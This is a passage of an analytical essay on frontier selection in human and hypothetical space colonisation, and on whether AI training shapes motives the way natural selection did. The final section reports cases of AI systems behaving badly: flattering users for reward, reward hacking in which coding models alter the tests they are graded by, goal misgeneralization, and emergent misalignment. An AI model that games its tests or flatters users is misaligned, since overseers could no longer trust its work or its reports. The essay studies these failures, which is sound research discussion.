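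People from large families also tended to have large families themselves on the frontier, but not in the core. Moreau and colleagues infer that fertility evolves during a range expansion. But daughters may inherit the tendency to have large families through custom as well as through genes. In *Relaxed Selection During a Recent Human Expansion*, Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues mention social transmission of fertility as one proposed reason why some rare genetic variants became common in Quebec so quickly.

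Peischl and colleagues also found signs of surfing. They compared the DNA of 51 people whose ancestors had lived mostly on the frontier with that of 51 whose ancestors had lived mostly in the core. The frontier group was twice as likely to have two copies of rare and very harmful variants. This difference arose within six to nine generations. Peischl and colleagues think it had a fairly small effect on French Canadians' overall fitness.

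The Quebec result may not apply to earlier migrations. The biological anthropologist Adam Van Arsdale points out in *Better to be on the leading edge* that these settlers were farmers, and that such a rise in fertility is harder to imagine among hunter-gatherers with tighter limits on food.

Genealogies record marriages and births but not motives. A couple could have gone to the frontier because they wanted a farm, and had more children there because they could feed them. The settled area would have grown just as fast as if they had wanted to extend it.

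### A gene for migration?

Some researchers have looked for a more direct link between migration and temperament in DRD4, a gene for one of the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger. Part of the gene repeats a different number of times in different people, and the version with seven repeats, 7R, is often called a gene for novelty-seeking.

*Novelty-seeking DRD4 polymorphisms are associated with human migration distance out-of-Africa* (2011) reports that certain variants of the DRD4 gene are associated with how far a population's ancestors travelled from Africa, even after allowing for the populations' general genetic history. It proposes that rapid migration into new habitats selected for people who reacted less strongly to unfamiliar stresses. *DRD4 and the Impulsive Mind* (Rehman, Valle and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, repeats the claim that the 7R variant is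 over-represented in migratory populations and suggests that it helped to promote exploration.

7R is not common in every population whose ancestors migrated far. A recent review, *The dopamine hypothesis for ADHD*, gives its frequency as about 48 percent among Native Americans but under 2 percent in Asian populations, though the ancestors of East Asians also travelled a very long way from Africa. Selection could explain the high American figure, but a variant can also become common by luck in a small founding population, as happened with the beetles. The 2011 study adjusts for genetic history to address this, but the adjustment compares one gene with the average of many, and a single gene can drift far from that average.

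Searches for signs of selection in the gene itself have not strengthened the case. The title of *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele* states its result, and according to the review, random drift can explain how common 7R is in African and European populations.

The link between 7R and behaviour is also uncertain. *The effect of the 7R allele at the DRD4 locus* reports an effect on risk tolerance among fishermen in Senegal. But a meta-analysis, *Association of the Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Gene and Approach-Related Personality Traits*, noted at the outset that the evidence on novelty-seeking was uncertain. In a much larger study, *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity indicates shared pathways*, Clifton, Perry and colleagues (2018) searched the genomes of 436,236 people for influences on self-reported willingness to take risks.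 They found 26 relevant regions, which pointed to genes involved with GABA, a different chemical messenger from dopamine. Such studies can miss repeated sequences like the one in DRD4, so this does not rule out a small effect of 7R. It does suggest that many genes influence boldness and that none of them should be called the gene for migration.

Even if the migration hypothesis is correct, 7R gave its carriers a calmer response to unfamiliar things, or a liking for them, rather than an urge to spread. Rehman and colleagues also link the variant to impulsivity and vulnerability to substance use, neither of which expands a person's territory. A taste for novelty might lead someone to migrate, but they might also satisfy it close to home, for example by drinking.

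## Whether selection would make spacefaring civilizations expansionist

Frontier selection probably helped make cane toads faster without making any toad want to cross Australia. It required only inherited differences in speed and empty land ahead. Colonists spreading from star to star might meet the same conditions. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how those at the front would then behave.

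Suppose some colonists average 0.50 times the speed of light, including stops, and others average 0.51. After 1,000 years, the faster colonists are 10 light-years ahead. If colonies inherit their founders' habits, only the faster colonists will remain at the leading edge, even if the slower ones are more numerous and lead better lives.

### How the model works

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A "seed", a craft able to start a colony, lands at an oasis. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds, and the first seed to reach an empty oasis keeps it. If x is the distance between a colony and its offspring, and T is the time between one landing and the next, a line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T.

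If the sites ahead are empty, the number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

Seeds travel at speed v, so the flight takes x/v, and the colony has the rest of the generation, T − x/v, to grow. By the end of that time, it has gathered resources R for launching seeds, not counting what it used to build the launcher. Each seed takes C of these resources, more if it is faster or better shielded, so the colony can launch R/C seeds. On average, it has to launch A seeds for one to arrive. A increases with distance because dust and breakdowns destroy seeds in flight.

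The colonists at the leading edge will be those who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. A line with G below 1 shrinks and eventually dies out. If G is above 1, some members of the line could launch a little sooner or fly a little further, lose more seeds, and still replace themselves. Those members would become the new leading edge. This continues until G equals 1, when an average of one seed from each colony survives, however many it launches.

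In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still flying fail every 5 light-years. A colony that has grown for 200 years can launch 1,024 seeds.

| Distance flown (light-years) | Seeds that survive | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 280 | 0.143 |
| 50 | 1 | 300 | 0.167 |
| 60 | ¼ | 320 | 0.188 |

Colonists who fly 40 light-years at a time have the most offspring, since each colony founds four more. But over ten of their generations, or 2,800 years, they cover 400 light-years, while colonists who fly 50 light-years at a time cover about 467. Those who fly 60 light-years at a time advance even faster, but their numbers fall by three quarters each generation.

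The time spent at each oasis also affects average speed. If a colony left after 100 years with only 16 seeds, it could fly just 20 light-years and still replace itself, averaging 0.143 of light speed. If it waited 400 years and launched 4,096 seeds, it could fly 60 light-years, but its average speed would fall to 0.115. Hanson shows more generally that when seeds are equally likely to fail in every light-year of the journey, colonists at the edge wait to launch until their colony's growth has begun to slow. They would also devote many resources to shielding. In the example, shielding that halved the failure rate would let a colony replace itself with 32 seeds instead of 1,024, so it would be worthwhile even if each seed took 30 times the resources to build.

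A colony at the edge can't spend much on anything besides growth and seeds without falling behind its rivals. If it spent half its resources on its own comfort, it would launch 512 seeds, which would fly 45 light-years, and it would advance about 7 percent more slowly. After 10,000 years it would be more than 100 light-years behind.

### What the model assumes

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary, or can change, and that colonies have enough autonomy to act on them. Selection could not favor some colonies' strategies over others if all colonists shared the same fixed values or every colony had to follow the founders' policy. He also assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases. If a colony could own a distant star by registering a claim, it would have no need to rush there. Finally, colonization has to continue long enough for the fastest strategies to take over the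 front before it meets a wave of colonists from elsewhere.

Hanson adds further conditions in a less technical account, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. He assumes that technology has stopped improving, that an established colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, and that colonists' "personalities", meaning their goals, strategies and habits, stay fairly stable from one generation to the next. He estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the full set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

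The variation can be small, because a few colonists are enough to begin an expansion. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, expects some of our descendants to colonize other stars even if most are content to stay home. He notes that when imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, competing peoples in Europe eventually filled the gap. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes a similar point against the idea that civilizations would limit themselves for the sake of sustainability. It says many arguments for this idea commit the "monocultural fallacy" of assuming that everyone will behave alike.

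Advanced beings might also outgrow Darwinian aims. A passage quoted on Centauri Dreams (2008), a website about interstellar flight, criticizes technological optimists for imagining that posthumans will use new means to pursue the same biological ends. Hanson replies that organisms have always been free to pursue other purposes. Crabgrass spreads without trying to fulfil a biological imperative. Creatures whose purposes happen to lead them to reproduce more will come to dominate, whatever those purposes are.

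This is a good reply, but it supports only a tendency to expand. It gives no reason to think the colonists would want to expand for its own sake.

### Do expansionists destroy themselves?

Some astronomers have argued that selection would favour restraint. In passages that Hanson quotes, Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the huge distances between stars limit every civilization's growth, and that only those that replace material growth with other goals will survive. He expected the galaxy to fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations do not last long once they invent apocalyptic weapons, so the only societies that live long enough to colonize much of the galaxy are those least likely to try to conquer it.

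In an earlier report, *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) conclude that every long-lived society must practise strict population control. A population that grows by 2 percent a year multiplies about 20,000 times in 500 years. They calculate that even colonists who could spread at the speed of light would by then have filled every habitable planet they had reached, so their growth would have to slow.

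The calculation shows that neither ruthless nor gentle colonists can keep growing at 2 percent. It also applies mainly to settled regions. Colonists at the front have empty sites ahead of them, and in Hanson's model they only have to replace themselves.

Newman and Sagan also imagine a society that has abolished ageing. Its members would have more to lose from a dangerous voyage, so selection might leave a population that cares strongly about long life and has little interest in leaving home. They explicitly assume that people reproduce at the same rate whether or not they care about long life. If travellers had room for more children than those who stayed behind, as settlers on the Quebec frontier did, selection could favour leaving instead.

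Their main model treats settlement as a kind of diffusion, like muskrats wandering away from where they were born, and finds that it spreads very slowly. A wave from the nearest civilization could have reached Earth only if that civilization had lasted more than 30 million years, or 13 billion years if its population did not grow. But the model describes the average movement of colonists and includes no inherited differences between them, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if some colonies were quicker to send out settlers than others.

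Hanson objects that even if a single nuclear crisis eliminated every civilization with a strong tendency to colonize, that tendency would eventually return among the survivors' descendants, provided they were still free to vary. Settling an empty star system also does not require attacking anyone, and he sees no reason to think that an interest in colonization goes with an interest in war, except that groups at the height of their power tend to have more of both.

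A hypothetical case shows how reliable the filter would have to be. Suppose that 100 civilizations are restrained and 100 are expansionist, and that 99 of the expansionists destroy themselves. If each restrained civilization keeps to one star and the surviving expansionist settles a million, expansionists will hold 99.99 percent of the settled stars. Once their colonies are far enough apart, no single war is likely to destroy them all. Sagan and Newman seem to have recognized this difficulty, because they wrote that the change of character must extend, with very high precision, to every state and every individual. Weapons that destroy most reckless civilizations, but not all, seem unlikely to meet that standard.

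Restraint could also win because a colony with nowhere to go has to live with the damage it does to its home. *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) simulates civilizations that treat their planets either as parasites treat a host or as partners. The partners do better when travel between stars is slow, much as slow-breeding species do well on remote islands, but the parasites win above a critical speed. That speed is close to the record for human spacecraft, and the paper concludes that partners probably dominate the galaxy. This conclusion follows only if most civilizations never travel much faster than we do now, which seems doubtful for civilizations that can colonize other stars.

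### Colonists who can wait

Carl Shulman made a better objection to Hanson's argument in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He accepts that civilizations would race to colonize space but denies that a civilization must value expansion for its own sake to win. He imagines two civilizations that begin to colonize an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich and happy lives.

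Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because their probes could put off making happy lives until there was nowhere left to go. Each probe would have to carry an extra instruction, but it would already need an enormous store of technical and astronomical data and much heavier equipment, so he guesses that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than the difference that luck with meteorites would make.

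The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how far colonists can spread. Without that limit, even such a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. At the speeds in the first example, 0.50 and 0.51, the gap after 10 billion light-years would be nearly 200 million light-years. How far selection changes colonists' values therefore depends on how much those values slow them down. Colonists would lose a lot of ground by pursuing comfort while they are still spreading, but almost none by waiting until they have finished.

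One commenter on the post, apparently Hanson, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of the resources if they began with a large share of the front, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter worried that colonies might have to devote everything to attack and defence forever. Shulman's plan does depend on colonies being able to hold what they have claimed, as does Hanson's model.

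Shulman also argues that the colonists' values need not drift. A computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct the errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than genetic mutations. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) agrees about copying but points out that minds also change as they learn, mature, acquire new abilities and combine with other minds, and that the results may be hard to predict. Colonists intelligent enough to build an industrial economy around an unfamiliar star may also be able to revise their values.

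The number of generations therefore matters. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) contrasts Hanson's many short hops, which give evolutionary pressure plenty of time to act, with a plan to send probes directly to distant galaxies. Suppose that each new colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning its founders' aims. Crossing 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way, takes 2,000 hops of 50 light-years, and only about 14 percent of lines of colonies would arrive with their aims unchanged. With five long hops, more than 99 percent would. A rare change could still matter on a wide front, because one faster line can spread by displacing its neighbours, but with long hops it would have few generations in which to do so.

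Sandberg's calculations also weaken the link between haste and success. In one case, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group taking the same direct route would need 361 years. But it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby systems and then leaves at a higher speed. It has to gather for at least 7 years and no more than about 40. Sandberg notes that the richer group could have done the same. If two groups have the same technology and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, regardless of which is more eager.

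Dust and radiation also limit how fast probes can fly. Once every group flies at that limit, flight speed no longer gives any of them an advantage. Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not waste a significant share of the universe's resources, but warns that badly chosen rules could still waste a great deal.

### Stopping the race

Preventing competition is another way to keep selection from determining the colonists' values. Bostrom considers agents who spend some of their resources on things worth having for their own sake, such as friendship, art and play, while their competitors spend everything on growth. He argues that if the competitors were going to win, only a "singleton" could prevent it, though he doesn't predict that they will. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine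 or a shared moral code that enforces itself.

A singleton has no rivals, so it can maintain policies that reduce its growth. A smaller power could tax growth and subsidize play within its borders, but rival powers that did not would outgrow it, and selection would return among the powers themselves. Stopping new competitors from arising would not be enough either, because some people alive today would already be willing to make endless copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could.

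It would still have to control colonies many light-years away. Bostrom suggests that it build into every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws, including a law that all offspring must have the same desire. It could also postpone colonization until it knew how to do this reliably. Hanson, however, thinks the opportunity to control colonists will not last. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later, better-equipped expeditions can overtake any colonists who break the rules. When that growth slows, those who have left at high speed will soon be beyond the reach of threats and rewards.

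Central control would stop selection from deciding the outcome, but it would not guarantee restraint. A singleton that wanted the whole galaxy could take it without competition. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might become a permanent and oppressive regime, so using one to prevent competition could turn out worse than competing and losing.

### The front and the typical colonist

If Hanson's assumptions hold and nobody stops the race, his model would describe colonies at the leading edge, but most colonies would be behind it. If the settled region is a sphere and the front is the outer 1 percent of its radius, the front contains only about 3 percent of the volume. If the front instead has a fixed width, its share shrinks as the sphere grows.

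The two versions of the model differ on the other 97 percent. In the 1998 paper, colonists who have fallen behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they leave as soon as they can to chase the front. Few remain, and the region resembles land after a wildfire, with the easily burnt fuel gone and much of the rest untouched. This could be why the sky looks empty to us. But *The Great Filter*, from the same year, treats the empty sky as evidence that no such expansion has come this way, arguing that advanced life would visibly change what it colonized. The empty sky is therefore poor evidence about what colonists would be like.

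In the later account, a few colonists stop competing to expand and stay where they are. This slows their line's advance very little. In the earlier invented example, a colony that left a thousandth of its resources to those who stayed would advance about one part in 10,000 more slowly, and the slowdown would be smaller still if only colonies far behind the front did this. Since established colonies are hard to invade, those who stay can fill the whole region with their descendants, and the typical inhabitant of a colonized galaxy would then descend from one of them. Hanson accepts that selection at the front works only weakly against staying, and that the traits of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary".

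Even at the front, the model predicts colonies' behavior, not their motives. Hanson describes two kinds of colonist who could end up there. One has inherited a tendency to build seeds a certain number of years after landing and send them a certain distance, and may not adjust when conditions change. The other wants to win the race above all else and works out how. Only the second has a drive to expand. The first is an adaptation-executer, like the toads. Shulman's Eudaimonians would be a third kind, who race for the sake of something else. Hanson thinks the colonists who want to win could come to dominate the front, given enough generations and good calculation. But all three kinds would look much the same from outside until the empty sites ran out.

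We can also infer little about the people in a colony from how the colony behaves. A seed might carry one mind or the information to build trillions, but the model includes only when the colony launches its seeds and how far they go. A colony could keep up with the front because a small launch authority followed an old rule, even if nearly everyone else had no interest in the stars.

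## Whether training shapes AI motives as selection shaped ours

Natural selection gave humans desires for food, sex, status and children, none of which is a desire for fitness itself. AI developers similarly build their systems by scoring behaviour and keeping whatever scores well. They write the training procedure and choose the examples, but, as with human desires, nobody writes the dispositions that result. If training resembles selection in the relevant ways, a trained system might end up wanting something other than what its developers trained it for.

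### How training changes a network

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Gradient descent improves the parameters in small steps. A computer runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and how sharply. It moves each parameter a little in that direction and repeats the process with the next example.

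Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. For an input of 2 the right output is 6, and the error is the square of the difference. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so raising w slightly reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After enough steps, w is very close to 3.

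A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of parameters, but gradient descent changes them in the same way. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous number of texts. The error is large when the model gives the actual next word a low probability.

Developers then use reinforcement learning for tasks where nobody has written down the right answer. The model tries a response, a person or a program scores it, and the computer makes high-scoring responses more likely. In a simple version, the change to the parameters, θ, is

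Δθ = α × R × ∇log π(a)

Here a is the response the model produced, π(a) is the probability it gave that response, and ∇log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that makes the response more likely. α is the step size, and R is the reward, which only sets how far the parameters move. The formula does not give the network a desire for reward or a concept of it, although a network might acquire either if that helped it get more reward.

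In an invented example, a model can answer users frankly or flatter them. It has one parameter, the logarithm of its odds of flattering, and begins by doing each half the time. Users approve of 80 percent of flattering answers and 60 percent of frank ones, and approval earns a reward of 1. If p is the chance of flattery, the parameter changes on average by

α × p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.6)

per answer. With a step size of 1, flattery rises to 90 percent after about 66 answers and to 99 percent after about 540.

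This looks a lot like selection. When two variants breed true, the change in one variant's share, p, is also proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in their fitness. In both cases, a variant that never appears cannot spread, however well it would have done. But the two processes differ in what they change and what they leave behind, and so do two other processes that people compare with training.

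| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning in a lifetime | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes | Genomes | Connections in one brain | Parameters of one network |
| What decides the score | Who leaves more offspring | What the breeder looks for | Pleasure, pain and failed predictions | Errors and rewards the developers define |
| What lasts | Genomes of those that bred | Genomes of chosen animals | Changes in the brain, until death | The adjusted parameters |
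| The product | A genome that builds a learner | A genome that builds a learner | An individual with particular motives | A network with particular dispositions |

### The argument from proxies

Yudkowsky and Soares titled the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "You Don't Get What You Train For". In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online material, they argue that gradient descent repeatedly amplifies whatever does well on a set of behavioural measurements, even though that may not be what the programmer intended. They say it tends to favour whichever mechanism most easily makes behaviour more useful right away, even if this gives the machine an unintended drive.

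The taste for sugar that now leads people to ice cream was such a mechanism. According to this argument, a trained AI's goals could have as little to do with its developers' intentions as ice cream has to do with fitness, and the developers couldn't discover those goals by inspecting the network. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* explains that nobody can predict from a person's DNA how they will behave in a wide range of conditions, and that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of parameters relate to what it does.

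Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a more cautious version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* in 2019. They pointed out that selecting systems by some criterion can produce a system that pursues a different goal, and gave human evolution as an example. This shows that a mismatch is possible, while Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect one.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, explains why good behaviour during training doesn't reassure the pessimist. Our ancestors would have seemed to be maximizing their fitness well, and it became clear that fitness wasn't their goal only once they had more options. The optimist replies that aliens who studied those ancestors closely could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun.

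The optimist has a point. Predicting the invention of ice cream would have been very hard, but someone who watched people eat honey could have guessed that they would like ice cream. The proxies are less mysterious if we start from what people did and enjoyed rather than from the abstract idea of fitness.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples from current AI also fit the optimist's view fairly well. They suggest that their account likely explains part of why language models state falsehoods with confidence ("hallucination") and flatter their users, sometimes to the point of inducing psychosis. But they also say that training often reinforced models for flattery. In the invented example above, anyone who knew the two approval rates could have predicted the result. The developers of such a model would have a serious problem, because they would have got what they rewarded rather than what they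 wanted, but they could have foreseen it.

### A genome that builds a learner

The main objection to the comparison is that selection never shaped a mind directly. It shaped genomes, which build brains, which then learn for decades. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this explains both why human abilities grew so suddenly and why human values have so little to do with fitness. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems become much more capable and the methods that kept them safe stop working.)

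Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection adjusts the genome once. Most of what the brain learns is lost when the person dies. Selection also cannot intervene when a child is learning something that will not help it to reproduce. The brain learns from its own rewards and failed predictions, neither of which measures fitness.

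Pope says that to repeat this, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose own training signal left out human values, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that designed it, and then let it run unsupervised. He compares the pessimists to people who worry that all cars may explode because one manufacturer's did, when that manufacturer had used landmines as hubcaps. The only lesson he sees for other manufacturers is not to use landmines.

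He also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system behaving differently in new conditions. People keep learning throughout their lives, so an ancestral hunter and a modern office worker are separate products of similar learning processes in different surroundings. To test whether a system's goals survive a change of conditions, we would have to put a single system that had finished learning into new surroundings.

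But some people have made nearly that move. The first adults to take the contraceptive pill had grown up without it but could see its appeal. They were still learning, as Pope would point out, but they chose it to satisfy desires they already had.

The objection is also stronger for learned motives, such as wanting to become a violinist, than for built-in ones, such as a baby's liking for sweetness. The researcher Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), wrote that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with a school of thought, including Tooby and Cosmides, in which such learning matters less, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. If most of our motives are built in, selection shaped them fairly directly, and comparing it with training makes more sense.

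Some critics add that genes could hardly have specified a goal as abstract as fitness. A language model, by contrast, can define inclusive fitness and has detailed information about what people value, so training could in principle give it motives based on ideas that selection could not use. This removes one obstacle, but a system can understand its developers' goals without sharing them, just as Yudkowsky understands inclusive fitness very well but does not pursue it.

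AI systems might contain learners of their own. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists, among its more tenuous possible parallels between evolution and AI training, that language models seem to learn from the text in front of them by something like gradient descent, much as evolution produced brains that learn. If so, developers have built a learner inside a learner. Pope doubts that a large imbalance between the two levels would be useful. He cites a method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer one, and a later finding that researchers could remove almost all of the inner learning and get about the same performance. That evidence comes from systems designed with two levels. It is weaker evidence about a language model that picks up information while working on a long task, with no trainer correcting its conclusions.

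### Was fitness ever the target?

Other critics object to the first step of the argument, that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Suppose a moth breeder has 50 pale moths and 50 dark ones, and prefers the pale ones. The breeder lets 40 pale moths and 20 dark ones breed, and all of them have equally large broods. The pale moths are then twice as fit as the dark ones, but the breeder selected for paleness, not fitness. The difference in fitness measures how strongly the breeder favoured paleness, and if the breeder had preferred dark moths, they would have been fitter.

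The same holds without a breeder. When soot blackened the trees around English factories, birds found pale peppered moths more easily, and dark moths became common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths recovered. We can say that selection favoured fitness throughout, but the colour that made a moth fit changed. On this view, selection favoured people who ate, courted, made friends and looked after their children, and people still do those things. An AI trained to a constant standard should be more reliable than we are, because nobody would keep changing what it had to do.

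The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that we should describe nature's selection the same way we describe a farmer's. If we say farmers breed cows for milk, and not for "fitness", then we should say nature bred humans to hunt, gather, mate, find allies and avoid disease. Described this way, what humans want looks much closer to what they were selected for.

This is a useful correction, and it agrees with what earlier sections found about proxy motives. But it is a weak reason for confidence about AI, because whatever a creature wants, we can say afterwards that selection favoured it all along. One reader of the moth argument asked what it would mean for this view to make a false prediction. The rewarded behaviour can be described in many ways, and a developer needs to know beforehand which description will still fit the system in new situations, which the redescription doesn't provide.

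If reward only scales the size of each training step, we shouldn't assume that a trained model will pursue reward, any more than we assume that people pursue fitness. The behaviour that the model tries and that training reinforces matters as much as the reward. Researchers have found that a system that learns from a fixed record of past actions can sometimes perform well and safely even with the wrong rewards, including zero for everything. Developers who want to predict a model's motives therefore have to look at the examples it learned from as well as how they scored those examples.

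### Trainers as breeders

AI developers choose what to score, watch the results and change the scoring if they don't like them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore considers animal breeding a better comparison than natural selection. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, the humans they bred would quite probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and most intelligent humans continued to run the programme carefully, he thinks it might work until the humans it produced were far beyond present human abilities.

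Unlike nature, breeders can act on what they see. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, another essay by Pope, there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so evolution could not select against our ancestors' desire for it. Developers who find a model doing the equivalent can penalize that behavior.

Training also allows much finer control than breeding. A breeder must wait for a promising animal to be born and can choose only among whole animals. *The Standard Analogy* points out that nobody could hope to breed an animal that speaks perfect English, which language models learned to do from scratch. The optimist attributes this partly to the amount of guidance. Selection acts on an animal's whole life through the number of descendants it leaves, while developers can provide billions of examples that pair an input with the right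 output. More examples leave a network fewer ways to fit them all.

Breeding has produced surprises, however. The pessimist in the dialogue brings up beetles that responded to selection for small populations by eating one another's young, and hens that laid more eggs than their neighbours by bullying them. Bulldogs and pugs have the looks that breeders wanted but have trouble breathing. In each case the animals met the standard but caused or suffered harm that it did not cover.

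Tigers show how large such a gap can be. Their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so selection could leave tigers a colour that is startling to humans without making them any easier for a deer to see. One defender of Yudkowsky and Soares uses the tiger to argue that developers are in the deer's position. They can select for good behaviour on every measure they know how to check, but a model may vary freely on the others. Breeders start with a familiar animal and cannot change it very much in a few generations, whereas a neural network could in principle become almost anything that passes the tests.

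A bad system could in principle pass every test, but training doesn't select at random from all the systems that would pass. Optimists cite the widely held view that networks generalize because gradient descent favours simple solutions. Among the many functions that fit a set of examples, it tends to find ones without elaborate exceptions. A model that was helpful on every tested day and treacherous on all others would need some way to tell the days apart. So the number of bad systems that would pass the tests doesn't by itself show that a bad outcome is likely.

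Simplicity doesn't always favour the developers, though, since the bully hen was a simple solution too. To predict what training will produce, we need to know which solution is simplest for a particular network with particular examples, and neither side has a general way of working that out. The optimist admits this. She thinks we will be able to tell when "train for X and get X" works once we have a complete theory, but that we have only a rough idea of that theory so far.

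Pretraining may make the breeding comparison fairer than the tiger argument implies. By the time developers begin to reward a chatbot for being helpful, it has already learned to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. Like a breeder's first dogs, it already has many behaviours, and the later training mostly makes some of them more common. Many setups also penalize the model for drifting too far from how it responded before.

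### A child as the closer comparison

Learning within a lifetime resembles training more than selection does. A brain starts with partly random connections and adjusts them through small local changes. It learns both by predicting what comes next and by being rewarded. Humans also learn a lot from language. Pope thinks analogies with this kind of learning are much more informative than analogies with evolution, but only because he finds the evolutionary ones so uninformative. He does not think even human learning is a very informative comparison.

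Children are a more mixed example than contraception. Most children who are treated kindly grow up caring about other people to some extent, so rewards can produce motives roughly like the ones parents hope for. Few people grow up wanting only the sensation of reward. But children also learn to appear obedient when adults are present, and some grow up with values that surprise the people who raised them.

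Parents also have far less control over rewards than developers do. They can praise a child, but they can't stop cruelty or a successful lie from feeling good, because the brain's basic rewards come from the genome. Developers can decide exactly what earns a reward, at least for behaviour they can recognize. Training resembles breeding in this control and childhood in the way it adjusts the learner, and natural selection has neither feature.

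A developer's greater control can also do more damage. If a parent unknowingly rewards flattery, friends, teachers and the child's own sense of shame still discourage it. In the invented example of the flattering model, the model had no such influences.

### What trained systems have done

Some critics would drop all these comparisons because we now have many trained systems to examine. Asking what evolution suggests about them is a bit like estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of past wars when we could look at the armies. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* poses a fair challenge in its title to anyone who relies on the comparison. One of the parallels it lists seems reasonable. People who attack AI systems with misleading inputs usually beat the defenders, and evolution is also full of arms races. But a parallel noticed after the fact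 is weaker evidence than a prediction.

The clearest cases of goal misgeneralization come from simple games. In a 2022 experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse could still find its way through the maze, but it went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

During training, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" had earned the same reward in every maze, so the reward could not steer gradient descent toward one over the other. Going to the corner may also have been easier to learn, because it doesn't require recognizing cheese. If the cheese had been somewhere else in one maze out of 50, a mouse that went to the corner would have done worse than one that went to the cheese in 200 of 10,000 training mazes.

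The experiment confirms that a system can score perfectly in training and still have a different goal from its trainers'. It also supports the critics, because the mouse did what had earned reward in the past, and anyone who looked at the training mazes could have seen the problem and fixed it. Fixing a training set is harder when developers don't know which two goals it fails to separate, and a conversation has far more possibilities than a maze.

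Systems sometimes learn what their trainers intended. *The Standard Analogy* mentions networks trained on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers who looked inside such a network found that it had learned a method for doing the addition and had not just memorized the answers. The pessimist accepts this result but denies that it is evidence about whether a system will learn to care about people.

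Image classifiers fall somewhere in between. They can do well on ordinary photographs but give nonsensical answers to images altered slightly to fool them, which suggests that they are not using the features people use. Training them on such altered images reduces this mismatch. They become harder to fool, and the images that still fool them tend to affect human perception as well.

Language models also show reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. For example, a coding model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. This resembles the case of the bully hen more than that of the mouse, because the score itself was faulty. The mouse's score was right, but two different goals would have earned the same score in the training mazes.

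The problem may extend beyond cheating on coding tests. Researchers have found that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. They call this emergent misalignment. In 2023, Pope described the main effect of training as making a model do more of what it did before in similar situations. Emergent misalignment is hard to explain by that effect alone, but Pope also warned that less direct effects would be harder to predict, especially when models train on the outputs of other models.

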